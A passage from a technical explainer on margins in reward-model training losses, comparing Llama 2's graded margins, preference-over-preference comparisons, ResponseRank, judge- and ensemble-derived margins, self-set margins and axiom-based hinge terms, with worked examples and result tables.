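The largest gain was 1.6 points, on the clearest pairs. Across all pairs the margins added half a point or less. The researchers held out 1,000 examples from each of 14 batches, so the helpfulness test set had at most 14,000 pairs, and an accuracy of 62.5% on that many pairs has a standard error of 0.4 points. (Testing all three models on the same pairs makes the comparison somewhat more precise than that.)

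Tripling the margins slightly improved accuracy on the clearest pairs but lowered it from 55.0% to 54.3% on the near-ties. This may be because large margins keep the gradients large on clear pairs even after the network has ordered them correctly, which gives those pairs more influence on the shared parameters than the near-ties have. At a score gap of 0.5, the gradient of the loss with respect to the gap has a magnitude of 0.38 with no margin and 0.92 with a margin of 3. Touvron and colleagues accepted this kind of tradeoff because they considered accuracy on distinct responses the most important for improving the chat model.

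They were more concerned about the spread of the scores. A histogram of the test scores showed that margins pushed the scores towards two clusters, one high and one low, and that larger margins had a stronger effect. They warned that reinforcement learning algorithms can be sensitive to such a shift and recommended more work on calibration. The loss itself causes some of the widening, since adding a margin increases the score gap between two responses that minimizes the loss. In a separate check, the average scores from their reward models followed human quality ratings on a seven-point scale fairly well. This check doesn't settle the concern, because an average can rise steadily with quality even if most individual scores sit in one of two clusters.

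Meta dropped the margin a year later because its developers saw "diminishing improvements after data scaling" (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Grattafiori and colleagues, 2024). They also filtered out pairs with similar responses. More data could plausibly replace a margin, because clear differences recur across many pairs with consistent labels, and the plain logistic loss already widens the score gap when labels agree. The gain from the margin had been small to begin with, and Wang and colleagues later found no overall gain from a subtractive margin on their data.

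### Grades are not equally spaced

Both sets of margins in *Llama 2* space the four grades equally, but the grades only give an order. Converting the accuracy on each grade into log odds gives a rough estimate of the spacing, because log odds are on the same scale as score gaps under the Bradley-Terry model. The table uses the helpfulness model trained without margins and Meta's final safety model, each tested on its own kind of data.

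| Grade | Helpfulness accuracy | Log odds | Safety accuracy | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 79.1 | 1.33 | 94.3 | 2.81 |
| Better | 66.9 | 0.70 | 76.3 | 1.17 |
| Slightly better | 59.8 | 0.40 | 65.7 | 0.65 |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.5 | 0.18 | 55.3 | 0.21 |

The step from "better" to "significantly better" is about twice as large as the step below it for helpfulness, and about three times as large for safety. If the top and bottom helpfulness margins stayed at 3 and 0, the middle two would be about 1.4 and 0.6 instead of 2 and 1. These figures are rough because accuracy reflects both the model's errors and disagreement among people. Still, the same labels seem to cover a wider range for safety, where one response may be dangerous and the other harmless.

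The distances can also differ between annotators. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that people who agree on which response is better may still rate them inconsistently. An annotator's own standards may also drift. As Meta's chat models improved, the share of near-ties in each weekly batch rose sharply and the share of "significantly better" labels fell. Someone who sees mostly close pairs may begin to use the top grade for smaller differences.

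Equally spaced margins can also conflict across a chain of comparisons. If annotators find A slightly better than B, and B slightly better than C, two margins of 1 put A's score at least 2 above C's. That gap is the large margin for "better", but annotators may find A only slightly better than C. Log-vote margins avoid this conflict because each is the difference between values assigned to individual answers. Annotators for Llama 2 compared only two responses at a time, so their data would have contained few such chains. The ordinal models of Afsharrad and colleagues learn the spacing from the data but still assume that all annotators share the same thresholds.

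### Comparing two preferences with each other

Annotators can judge which of two preferences is stronger instead of using a numerical scale. Chittepu and colleagues called this judgment a preference over preferences. The labeler sees two contrastive pairs, which may have different prompts, and decides in which pair the preferred response is better by a larger margin. The idea comes from MACBETH, a decision analysis method that builds a numerical scale from qualitative comparisons of differences. In principle, under reasonable assumptions, comparisons of utility differences determine a utility function except for its zero point and unit.

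Let D_s be the score gap of the stronger pair and D_w that of the weaker. The loss is

−log sigmoid(D_s − stop[D_w])

where "stop" means that training treats D_w as a constant. The weaker pair's current gap thus becomes the stronger pair's margin. If D_s is 0.5 and D_w is 0.8, the loss pushes D_s up with a force of 0.57. Without the stop, training could also reduce the loss by shrinking D_w, and could even reverse the weaker preference.

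The researchers tested the loss in DPO, using scaled log-ratios instead of scores. Unmodified, the loss fluctuated and could explode. One likely cause is that when the gap for one pair grows, the margin grows for every pair ranked above it. They therefore computed the margin from a slowly updated copy of the model and limited it to between 0 and a maximum, which is another constant the developer must set.

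Their main experiments used a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses scored by language models. The researchers treated the difference between two responses' scores as the true preference strength and used it to determine which of two preferences was stronger. In "equal" sampling, every preference served as the stronger one equally often, while in "random" sampling, preferences were matched at random. The table gives averages over six seeds. The correlation is between the model's gaps and the score differences. The win rates against plain DPO are based on judgments by UltraRM, a larger reward model trained on UltraFeedback. The last column is the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

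| Training method | Pair accuracy | Correlation | RewardBench | Win rate over plain DPO | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 71.2 | 0.29 | 75.5 | – | 11.7 |
| Fixed margin of 1 | 71.2 | 0.29 | 75.8 | 54.9 | 11.7 |
| Score difference as margin | 71.9 | 0.34 | 77.5 | 61.3 | 12.4 |
| Score difference as weight | 72.1 | 0.34 | 77.1 | 53.7 | 11.0 |
| Preferences over preferences, equal | 80.0 | 0.24 | 76.7 | 57.8 | 12.3 |
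| Preferences over preferences, random | 71.1 | 0.36 | 78.9 | 62.4 | 14.2 |

Equal sampling raised pair accuracy by about 8 points because the model ordered more of the weak preferences correctly, but the model did worse on strong preferences. Its score on the reasoning part of RewardBench fell from 75.9 to 69.8. Random sampling left accuracy unchanged and led to the best generated responses, although its lead over using score differences as margins was within the error bars on the UltraRM test.

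Random sampling also changes how much each preference counts, because only the stronger one in a match produces a gradient. A preference stronger than 90% of the others trains the model in about 90% of its matches, while one near the bottom rarely does. Chittepu and colleagues compared the method to a weighted loss with a margin added. Weighting by score difference gave a win rate of only 53.7%, so weighting alone probably doesn't explain the result. However, that experiment used weights based on score rather than rank, so it doesn't separate the margin's effect from that of rank weighting.

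No person made any of these comparisons. In a second experiment, GPT-4.1-mini compared preferences with each other directly, using 5,000 from the same dataset. The win rate over plain DPO was 62.2%, compared with 56.9% when score differences were used as margins, but the lead on AlpacaEval 2 was within the error bars and RewardBench scores were nearly the same for every method. A human labeler would have to read two prompts and four responses for each judgment. It is not known whether people would make such judgments more consistently than they assign grades.

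### Ranking preferences within comparable groups

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison from two preferences to longer rankings, built from signals that annotation may already produce. These signals include agreement among annotators, stated preference strength, and response time, since people tend to choose faster when their preference is strong.

Signals such as response time are hard to compare across people, because a slow reader may take longer over an easy choice than a fast reader takes over a difficult one. The method therefore divides the comparisons into groups, for example one for each annotator, and ranks them by strength only within a group. It uses only the order of the response times, so a long break during one comparison can move that comparison to the bottom of its ranking but does not change the order of the rest.

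Training then fits the score gaps to each ranking with the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to longer lists. If D₁ belongs to the strongest preference in the group and D_k to the weakest, the probability of the ranking is the product, over j from 1 to k, of

exp(Dⱼ) / [1 + exp(Dⱼ) + exp(Dⱼ₊₁) + … + exp(D_k)]

The 1 in the denominator is exp(0), the term for an artificial last item with a gap fixed at zero. Every real preference should rank above this item, so minimizing the loss favors positive gaps as well as the right order. The loss is the negative logarithm of the product. For a group with a single comparison, it is the ordinary logistic loss, so a developer can mix in pairs that have no strength signal.

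For two comparisons, the probability can be rearranged as

sigmoid(D₁ − log(1 + exp(D₂))) · sigmoid(D₂)

The stronger preference thus has a subtractive margin of log(1 + exp(D₂)), a smooth version of max(0, D₂), where D₂ is the weaker preference's gap. This resembles the margin in preferences over preferences, but here D₂ also receives a gradient through the margin. The first factor pushes D₂ down, while the second pushes it up. When both gaps are zero, the net upward push is 2/3 on the stronger preference's gap and 1/6 on the weaker's.

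Kaufmann and colleagues first tested *ResponseRank* on simulated annotators. They generated choices and response times from known utilities in three ways, then multiplied the times by a random factor for each group to imitate fast and slow annotators. *ResponseRank* matched the plain logistic loss with 61% to 83% as much data. Ranking all the comparisons together, without groups, did only slightly better than the logistic loss. A regression that predicted the response times directly did worse than the logistic loss because it did not allow for differences in speed.

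In control tasks, including simulated walking and a highway merge, the preferences and their strengths came from the environment's true rewards. Policies trained on the resulting reward models tended to improve, but with five runs per setting the differences were often within the confidence intervals.

The test with human signals used MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers gave four annotations for each pair of responses. Using agreement among the four annotations as the signal raised the score on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, by 3.0 points over the plain logistic loss. This method also matched the logistic loss's final score with about 30% fewer pairs. Annotators' stated preference strength, "clear" or "slight", added only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.41). Response time did not help. The researchers suggested that the annotators'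 other tasks, such as writing justifications, obscured how long they took to choose. Random rankings also beat the logistic loss on held-out MultiPref pairs when both trained for three passes, so part of the improvement on that test came from regularisation. Random rankings gave no such advantage on RewardBench 2, where the gain required an informative signal.

Measuring agreement takes several labels per pair, while many preference datasets have only one. A developer who has four labels per pair can also train the plain logistic loss on each label separately, which already sets a wider score gap where more people agree. The baseline in this experiment used no information about preference strength, so the 3-point gain shows that agreement is worth using, but not that a ranking is the best way to use it.

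## Margins computed by judges, ensembles or the model itself

When votes or repeated human labels are not available, a developer can have a model estimate how much better one response is than the other. The estimate can come from a language model acting as a judge, an ensemble of preference models, or the preference model itself during training.

### A judge that critiques before it scores

For one 7-billion-parameter model, Rosset and colleagues replaced their constant margin of 0.25 for machine-written answers with margins derived from GPT-4's grades. They gave GPT-4 a question, its candidate answers, and guidelines on usefulness, relevance, truthfulness, groundedness and thoroughness. GPT-4 listed each answer's strengths, weaknesses and missing information, then scored each answer from 1 to 100.

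The critique came first because direct grading had worked badly. In a test on about 20,000 Stack Exchange answers, ChatGPT's scores were very skewed when it graded directly and closer to a normal distribution when it wrote a critique first. Grading answers side by side instead of one at a time worked better still.

The team then kept only the pairs whose scores differed by at least 5 points and computed a margin for each. They did not publish the formula that turns two scores into a margin, and plausible formulas give very different results.

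| Possible formula | Scores of 90 and 85 | Scores of 90 and 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference divided by 100 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Difference divided by 20 | 0.25 | 3.00 |
| Base-10 logarithm of the ratio | 0.02 | 0.48 |

All three formulas give margins that add up along a chain of answers, as the log-vote margins do. But pairs of human answers in the same training data kept their vote margins. On that scale, a margin of 0.60 means a vote ratio of 4 to 1, and a margin of 3.00 means 1,000 to 1. Anyone reproducing the model has to guess how to convert GPT-4 points to the vote scale.

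The judging also takes a lot of computation, but it is done only once, before training. The machine-written pairs covered up to 198,000 questions, and GPT-4 wrote a critique of every answer it scored.

### What changed with GPT-4's margins

The table compares the two 7-billion-parameter models. MS MARCO is a collection of search queries and passages, and the task is to rank the relevant passage first. The last four rows give the share of constructed pairs in which the model scored the intended answer higher. A language model made the combined answers by merging the two most upvoted answers to a question.

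| Test | Constant margin | GPT-4 margins |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, mean reciprocal rank | 74.9 | 74.9 |
| MS MARCO, mean reciprocal rank | 37.5 | 31.5 |
| WebGPT, pair accuracy | 59.9 | 61.3 |
| Answer written with evidence over one without | 74.3 | 81.3 |
| Relevant evidence over irrelevant evidence | 90.3 | 89.6 |
| Combined answer over the most upvoted | 99.0 | 59.0 |
| Combined answer over the second most upvoted | 99.2 | 78.4 |

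The WebGPT gain of 1.4 points is probably not due to chance, since with 17,622 test pairs each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.4 points. Annotators preferred the combined answer to the most upvoted one in 80% of 249 pairs, so the constant-margin model, at 99.0%, favoured combined answers much more often than people did, and the other model, at 59.0%, much less often. Against the second most upvoted answer, people chose the combined one 83% of the time, which is much closer to the other model's 78.4% than to the constant-margin model's 99.2%.

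A model that almost always prefers the combined answer may have learned to recognise how such answers are written. Rosset and colleagues similarly concluded from histograms of the two models' scores that even large preference models can overfit to the style and length of machine-written answers. They believed that fine-grained scores from a judge could help prevent this. The WebGPT result is consistent with that view, but the drop on MS MARCO has no obvious connection with style.

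The experiment also changed both the margins and the training pairs, because the 5-point filter removed pairs that GPT-4 rated nearly equal. The drops could come from smaller margins, missing pairs, or both. A third model trained on the filtered pairs with the constant margin would have separated these effects.

Tests with less filtering, including Chittepu and colleagues' test of score differences as DPO margins, show small gains. In *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, Qin, Feng and Yang (2024) had GPT-4 sort pairs from HH, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, into four grades much like those in Llama 2. Using the grades as margins in the logistic loss raised accuracy on the HH test set from 60.8% to 61.7%.

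### Ten reward models vote

An ensemble can measure preference strength without a judge. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (not the team behind HelpSteer2-Preference), trained ten reward models with 7 billion parameters each on the same HH pairs, shuffled differently for each model. The strength of a pair was the average of its ten score gaps:

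μ = (D₁ + D₂ + … + D₁₀) / 10

When a user asked for a singer's home address, the models scored the refusal an average of 9.16 higher than the response that supplied an address. Two similar replies to a request for a running routine differed by only 0.003. For a question about studying, the average difference was −5.86, so the models strongly favoured the response the annotator had rejected.

About a quarter of the training pairs had a negative average, even though the models had trained on those labels. Many of those labels were probably wrong. On validation pairs, GPT-4 agreed with the original label for 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest averages, 54.4% of pairs with averages near zero and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest averages.

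The researchers then sorted the training data by strength, split it into tenths and trained a new reward model on each. The two lowest tenths produced models that did worse than chance on the validation set, and flipping the labels improved those models. The next two produced models that performed at about chance level. The other six produced useful models, but the strongest tenth did not produce the best one. Its model's training loss quickly fell towards zero while the validation loss rose, which suggests that the model learned superficial patterns.

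The strength is therefore quite informative about whether a label is right. It was less useful as a margin. The published loss subtracts μ outside the logarithm, where it is a constant and has no effect on the gradient. The description in the text and the comparison with Llama 2 suggest that the intended loss was −log sigmoid(D − μ). In that form, a negative μ weakens the effect of a doubtful label. For the studying question, the gradient with respect to D would have magnitude 0.003 instead of 0.5 when the scores are equal.

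On the tenth of the data with the strongest preferences, margins alone helped a little because the gaps were already large. Label smoothing, which treats every label as slightly uncertain, helped more, and combining the two worked best. Among near-ties, margins helped slightly and smoothing hardly at all. Adding margins to the whole dataset improved accuracy, and Wang, Zheng and colleagues concluded that margins almost always help.

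But margins did not solve the problem of wrong labels, and in these experiments the ensemble was more useful for finding bad labels than for setting margins. With or without margins, accuracy on the original validation set peaked at around 4,500 steps, near the end of the first pass through the data, and then declined. On validation pairs labelled by GPT-4, the accuracy of both versions fluctuated, while that of models trained with flipped or smoothed labels was steady. The researchers also ran reinforcement learning without a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The language model's drift accelerated late in training with the plain and margin-trained reward models, but grew at a steady rate with reward models trained on corrected labels.

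The method requires ten extra training runs, and averaging removes only part of the error. If each model's error has variance s² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the average error over M models is

s² · [ρ + (1 − ρ)/M]

If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging ten models reduces the typical error by only 9%. The correlation could well be high here, because the models shared their data and architecture. If all ten overrate long responses, the average does too, and checking whether the models agree won't reveal the error.

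### The batch average as a margin

In their main method, Qin and colleagues used the average score gap of the current batch as the margin, but only for pairs whose own gap was below that average. All other pairs kept the plain logistic loss. The method needs no judge or ensemble, and it adds negligible computation because training already produces the gaps.

Suppose a batch has gaps of −1, 1.9, 2.1 and 5, so that the average is 2.

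| Score gap D | Margin | Push, plain loss | Push, batch-average rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 1.9 | 2 | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| 2.1 | none | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 5 | none | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The rule mostly affects pairs that are in the right order but have a below-average gap. Two pairs with almost the same gap, 1.9 and 2.1, receive very different pushes because they fall on opposite sides of the average. The margin also depends on which other pairs are in the batch, and it contains no information about how strongly people preferred one response over the other.

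The researchers expected margins to reduce the effect of noisy labels. This rule does not obviously do so, because a mislabelled pair tends to have a low or negative gap and therefore gets a margin. The harm is limited, since the plain loss already has a nearly maximal gradient on badly misordered pairs.

The team tested five models, from 410 million to 7 billion parameters, on six preference datasets. Accuracy rose in all 30 comparisons, by a median of 0.7 points. The largest gain was 6.3 points, for the smallest model on HH. Its baseline of 58.9% was more than 8 points below that of every larger model, so that baseline training run may have gone badly. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the average gain was 0.4 points. Some of these differences are within sampling error (the OpenAssistant test set has only 952 pairs), but gains in every comparison would be unlikely if the method had no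 effect.

Qin and colleagues chose the rule partly because more accurate reward models tended to have larger and more varied gaps between scores. This correlation does not show that widening the gaps makes a model more accurate, since scaling up all the scores also widens the gaps but leaves accuracy unchanged.

### The model's own likelihoods

A preference model usually loses the output layer that predicts the next token. Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ChARM*, kept that layer and used it to set the margin. Their model judges role-play, in which a chatbot speaks as a particular character. They reasoned that a model which can play a character well can also judge how well someone else does, so its likelihoods should show how confident it is in a label. Their "act-adaptive margin" is

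m = log P(y⁺|x) − log P(y⁻|x)

where P is the probability that the model's language output gives to a response. The margin is large when the model finds the preferred response much more likely. It is the same log odds that DPO takes from its frozen reference model and multiplies by β, but here it comes from the model in training. The full loss is −log sigmoid(D − m) plus 0.01 times the ordinary language-modelling loss, which keeps the likelihoods meaningful.

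The published formula sums log probabilities over all tokens, so the margin can depend heavily on the lengths of the responses. Suppose every token has a log probability of −1. If the preferred response has 80 tokens and the other has 120, the margin is 40, far larger than any ordinary score gap. If the lengths are reversed, the margin is −40 and the pair has practically no effect on training. Dividing each sum by the response's length would make both margins zero.

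Fang and colleagues derived the margin from Kullback-Leibler divergences between the model and two hypothetical distributions, one for each response. They dropped the entropies of these distributions because the entropies do not depend on the model's parameters. This omission matters because the method uses the value of the margin, and the dropped terms can differ from pair to pair. It would be harmless if the aim were to minimise the margin.

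The team trained Qwen2.5-7B on 4,600 to 4,900 expert-labelled pairs for each of two qualities: consistency with the character's background and attractiveness of the performance. The table shows agreement with human labels.

| Training | Consistency, seen characters | Consistency, new characters | Attractiveness, seen characters | Attractiveness, new characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain logistic loss | 62.2 | 50.8 | 58.2 | 52.0 |
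| Margin | 67.4 | 62.6 | 64.8 | 58.2 |
| Margin and language-modelling loss | 73.8 | 63.4 | 73.6 | 59.2 |
| Both, plus self-training | 74.4 | 64.4 | 73.8 | 62.6 |

The headline improvement of 13 points is the difference between the top and bottom rows. The margin alone accounts for about 8.5 points on consistency and 6.4 on attractiveness. These gains are much larger than those in the other experiments, but the baseline was little better than guessing on new characters. The language-modelling loss helped mainly with characters the model had already seen.

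For self-training, the researchers summed the score gap and the margin for each unlabelled pair and added the pairs with the highest totals to the training set. In the lowest group, they first rewrote the rejected responses to make them worse. With 4,800 labelled pairs at the start, average accuracy rose from 61.3% to 63.1% after two rounds and was back at 61.3% after four. The new-character figures in the table's last row match the best round for each quality, so the researchers seem to have used the test data to choose when to stop.

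The benefit also depended on the test when the team used the rewards to train chatbots with DPO. On CharacterEval, a Chinese role-play benchmark, Qwen2.5-7B's average rose from 3.25 to 3.26 with rewards from the plain model, and to 3.58 with rewards from the model trained with the margin and the language-modelling loss. On the team's own Chinese benchmark, the average fell from 3.87 to 3.76 with the plain model's rewards and was 3.87 with the other model's.

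### Optimal transport between responses

*APLOT* (2025) sets the margin from how similar two responses are and how far apart the model scores them. Similar responses with a small score gap should get a large margin, so that training concentrates on difficult pairs. The method first computes a cost for matching each preferred response i in a batch with each dispreferred response j, including responses to other prompts:

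Cᵢⱼ = γ · Sᵢⱼ + (1 − γ) · [1 − sigmoid(f(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − f(xⱼ, yⱼ⁻))]

S is the cosine similarity of the vectors that the transformer computes for the two responses, and γ sets its weight. With γ = 0.5, the loss is 0.69 for a pair with a similarity of 0.9 and a gap of 0.1, and 0.17 for a pair with a similarity of 0.3 and a gap of 3.

The second step uses optimal transport, which finds the lowest-cost plan for moving one distribution onto another. The plan T spreads each preferred response's weight over the dispreferred responses to keep the total cost low, with a bonus for spreading it evenly. The margin for pair i is the sum of Tᵢⱼ · Cᵢⱼ over all j.

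This step can undo much of the first. For example, a batch might contain two difficult pairs, each with a cost of 0.69. If responses to different prompts have a similarity of 0.2 and the same score gap of 0.1, matching them has a cost of only 0.34. With the published settings, the plan then places about 97% of each preferred response's weight on the dispreferred response to the other prompt, because that match has the lower cost. As a result, each pair's own difficulty has little effect on its margin.

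Another weakness of the comparison across prompts is that pairwise data don't determine the level of each prompt's scores. Adding 5 to every score for one prompt would fit the data equally well, but it would change the costs and therefore the margins.

The margins may also be very small. In a batch of N pairs, each response has a total weight of 1/N and no cost exceeds 1, so the margin cannot exceed 1/N. In a batch of 32, that is about 0.03, which would raise the gradient's magnitude at equal scores only from 0.500 to 0.508. PointMargin, a simpler version in the paper, sums the costs without these weights, so its margin can reach 32 in the same batch. Unless the code rescales one of them, comparing the two versions mostly means comparing small margins with large ones.

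*APLOT* reports faster convergence and higher accuracy than several other methods, on data both like and unlike its training data. But the similarity of two answers is an ambiguous guide to how large the margin between them should be. In Rosset and colleagues' data, ChatGPT corrupted the proverb "it takes one to know one" by changing the last word to "none". A large margin makes sense here because one answer is wrong, even though the two are almost identical. Two good paraphrases would be just as similar, and a large margin would force apart the scores of answers that people consider equal.

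### When a model's own gap sets its target

A margin m set from the model's current gap D changes as the model learns. In the hinge loss, setting m equal to D makes the loss zero for every pair, including misordered ones. In the logistic loss, the same choice keeps the push at 0.5 however wide the gap becomes. Suppose a pair's gap starts at zero and grows at a rate equal to the push. Under the plain logistic loss, the gap is 2.2 after 10 units of time and 4.6 after 100. With the margin equal to the gap, it is 5 after 10 units and 50 after 100, although the model has learned nothing new about the pair.

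The batch-average rule weakens this loop, because pairs above the average keep the plain loss and their gradients shrink. But the average still rises as the pairs below it move closer to it, and the margin rises too.

An ensemble's margins do not move during training, but they can count the same evidence twice. Suppose that 75% of annotators prefer response A to response B and that the ensemble has learned the correct log odds, 1.10. For a label that favours B, the ensemble's average gap is −1.10. If the margins keep their signs, the average loss is

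0.75 · log(1 + exp(1.10 − D)) + 0.25 · log(1 + exp(D − 1.10))

which is lowest when D − 1.10 is again 1.10. The new gap is 2.20, which implies that 90% of people prefer A. Using the new model's gaps as margins for a third model would give 3.30, or 96%. If the ensemble were right about every pair, its margins would only double all the gaps. Any improvement in ranking has to come from pairs that the ensemble or the new model has not fitted perfectly.

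The margin's effect also depends on whether gradients flow through it. Chittepu and colleagues held their margin constant when computing gradients, but the published formulas for the batch-average and act-adaptive margins do not mark the margin as constant. If gradients flow through a batch average that applies to every pair, adding the same amount to every gap leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss does nothing to increase the average gap. If they flow through the act-adaptive margin, training can lower the loss by making the rejected response more likely than the preferred one. The language-modelling loss has a weight of 0.01 and may be too weak to prevent this. Anyone implementing either method should detach the margin from the gradient.

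Methods in which the model sets its own margins also differ in which pairs get the largest margins. Act-adaptive margins are largest where the model is already confident in the label, while the batch-average rule and *APLOT* give larger margins to pairs that the model finds difficult. Since gains are reported for both approaches, some of the benefit may have little to do with measuring preference strength. Similarly, Kaufmann and colleagues found that random strength rankings beat the plain loss on one of their tests. A simple control is to shuffle the margins among the training pairs. If the shuffled margins help as much as the original ones, the improvement does not come from matching margins to particular pairs.

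### How a judge's errors reach the scores

A judge's margins do not depend on the model being trained, but the judge makes errors. On a set of difficult research questions, GPT-4's scores agreed with the majority of annotators on 65.4% of pairs. Rosset and colleagues' 220-million-parameter preference model, which used no GPT-4 margins, agreed on 66.8%.

Judges can also agree with people about which answer is better but disagree about how much better it is. Rosset and colleagues had both GPT-4 and annotators score answers from 1 to 10. The table gives the average difference for five types of pair.

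| Better answer and worse answer | GPT-4 | Annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Most upvoted, worst human answer | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| Most upvoted, answer to a related question | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| Most upvoted, answer with corrupted facts | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| Written from relevant evidence, from irrelevant evidence | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Combined answer, most upvoted | 1.6 | 1.8 |

GPT-4's gap is three times the annotators' for corrupted facts but slightly smaller than theirs for irrelevant evidence, so no single conversion factor can make the two columns match. A preference model trained to GPT-4's margins would learn that false claims are worse than irrelevant evidence, while the annotators' scores imply the reverse. But the annotators may have missed false claims that sounded plausible, since they preferred the accurate answer to the corrupted one only 61% of the time, compared with 87% for GPT-4.

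The same data give some evidence that GPT-4's grades can counter a bias towards machine style. Annotators scored an ordinary ChatGPT answer 0.5 points higher on average than the most upvoted human answer, while GPT-4 scored the human answer 0.3 points higher.

Random errors in margins also matter, because the hinge loss pushes scores apart when a margin is too large but does not pull them together when it is too small. Suppose a judge grades the same pair three times, giving margins of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. If the developer includes the pair once with each margin, the total hinge loss reaches zero only when the score gap is at least 0.6. Averaging the margins first lowers the required gap to 0.3.

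If a judge's error adds 0.5 to a learned gap, reinforcement learning with β = 0.5 multiplies the odds of the favoured response by a further factor of 2.7. Pair accuracy would not reveal the error. A developer can find it by having people grade a small held-out sample and comparing their grades with the model's score gaps, separately for each type of pair.

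## Turning axioms into inequalities and loss terms

A developer who deliberately makes a response worse knows which version is better without needing votes or grades from a judge. For example, a copy of an accurate answer with its facts falsified should score lower than the original. Researchers call a stated principle of this kind an axiom. Each axiom yields one or more inequalities between scores, and an inequality with a margin becomes a hinge term in the loss.

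The approach comes from search engine research. In 2004, Hui Fang, Tao Tao and ChengXiang Zhai proposed six constraints that any reasonable scoring formula should satisfy. For instance, if two documents are equally long, the one with more occurrences of the query word should score higher. Researchers used such constraints to analyse scoring formulas. Rosset, Mitra and colleagues used them to train a neural network in *An Axiomatic Approach to Regularizing Neural Ranking Models* (2019).

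### Three hinge terms for one search query

Each of their training examples was a query x with a relevant document y⁺ and a less relevant one y⁻. The researchers made an altered copy of each document, written here as ỹ⁺ and ỹ⁻, and added two terms to the hinge loss:

max(0, m − [f(x, y⁺) − f(x, y⁻)])
+ w · max(0, mₐ − s · [f(x, y⁺) − f(x, ỹ⁺)])
+ w · max(0, mₐ − s · [f(x, y⁻) − f(x, ỹ⁻)])

The first line is the ordinary loss for the labelled pair. In the other two, mₐ is the margin between a document and its copy, and w is the weight of the term (earlier formulas used the same letter for the weights of the final layer). The sign s is 1 if the alteration should lower the score and −1 if it should raise it. The team used four alterations:

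- TFC1-A inserts a query word at a random position. The copy should score higher.
- TFC1-D deletes every occurrence of one query word. The copy should score lower.
- TFC3 inserts a query word that the document lacks. The copy should score higher.
- LNC inserts several random words from the vocabulary. The copy should score lower.

The researchers drew one of the four at random for each document, so s could differ between the last two lines. The alterations follow the original axioms only loosely, because inserting a word lengthens a document but the axiom about query words compares documents of equal length.

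Suppose m = 1, the relevant document scores 0.6 and the other scores 0.2. The difference is 0.6 short of the margin, so the labelled pair adds 0.6 to the loss. Copies of the two documents with an extra query word score 0.65 and 0.35, which is 0.05 and 0.15 higher than the originals. If the weight w and the copies' margin mₐ are both 0.25, the copies add 0.25 × 0.20 and 0.25 × 0.10, and the total loss is 0.675. If w and mₐ are both 0.1, the first copy adds 0.005, the second adds nothing because it already meets its margin, and the total is 0.605.

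The weight sets how hard an axiom term pushes, and the margin sets when it stops. While all three terms are active, they move the four scores with these forces:

| Score | Alteration that should raise the score | Alteration that should lower the score |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant document | 1 − w | 1 + w |
| Its copy | w | −w |
| Less relevant document | −(1 + w) | −(1 − w) |
| Its copy | w | −w |

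When a query word is inserted into a copy of the relevant document, the axiom term pushes the original's score down, below the copy's, while the label term pushes it up. The two pushes cancel at w = 1, and three quarters of the upward push remains at w = 0.25.

The loss has no term that compares a modified copy of one passage with the other passage. An irrelevant passage should score higher after gaining a query word, but the loss does not penalize the modified copy if it outscores the relevant passage.

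### Smaller axiom terms for larger datasets

The researchers trained a ranking network on 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 MS MARCO queries, or on the full training set. They tried six values between 0.001 and 1 for each of w and mₐ. With 10,000 queries or fewer, the best values of both were at least 0.25. With more data, the best values were 0.1 or lower.

This matched the team's expectations that the axioms should contribute only a fraction of the loss when labels are plentiful, and that a document should lie closer to its altered copy than to a document of a different relevance grade. However, only the ratio of mₐ to m matters, and the team did not report m, so the value 0.1 is hard to reuse in another project.

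The benefit also shrank with more data. On the full dataset, the axioms raised mean reciprocal rank (MRR) from 26.07 to 26.94, or about 3%. With 10,000 queries, they raised it by 30%, and the network overtook BM25, a standard keyword formula, only with the axioms. The researchers also tested each alteration alone with 10,000 queries.

| Added to the labelled pairs (10,000 queries) | MRR |
|---|---|
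| Nothing | 15.36 |
| Insert a query word (TFC1-A) | 19.56 |
| Delete a query word (TFC1-D) | 18.38 |
| Insert a missing query word (TFC3) | 19.28 |
| Insert random words (LNC) | 11.47 |
| All four | 19.95 |

Inserting a query word accounts for 4.20 of the 4.59 points gained with all four alterations. The three helpful ones overlap because each trains the network to match query words, which it had learned poorly from the labels alone.

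Random words lowered the MRR by almost 4 points, although the axiom behind them sounds as sensible as the others. Rosset, Mitra and colleagues left the cause open. One possibility is that the network learned to spot words that didn't belong in their sentences. Real passages rarely contain such words, so that skill would not help rank them, and a network that instead learned to penalise length could push good long passages down. An inequality can be true and still teach the wrong lesson if the altered copy has an easy giveaway. (The table has no run with the three helpful alterations and without the random words, which would have shown whether the axiom also hurt in combination.)

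The axiom terms can also be combined with a main loss that isn't a hinge loss. In a second experiment, on 500,000 queries from a commercial search engine, the main loss was the squared error between the score and a human relevance grade. Adding the axiom terms raised NDCG for the top result, on a scale of 0 to 100, from 44.0 to 45.4 on a sample that reflected how often people searched for each query. The grades fix the scale of the scores here, so mₐ is a fraction of a relevance grade instead of an arbitrary unit.

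### Six axioms for long answers

Language models made much subtler alterations possible. In their 2023 work on long answers, Rosset and colleagues had ChatGPT write whole answers that were better or worse on one principle, and combined them with human answers from Stack Exchange. In the table, ChatGPT had search results for the "open-book" answers but not for the "closed-book" ones.

| Axiom | Preferred answer | Dispreferred answer |
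|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | Human answer with more votes | Human answer with fewer votes |
| Relevance | Any answer to the question | Answer to a related question |
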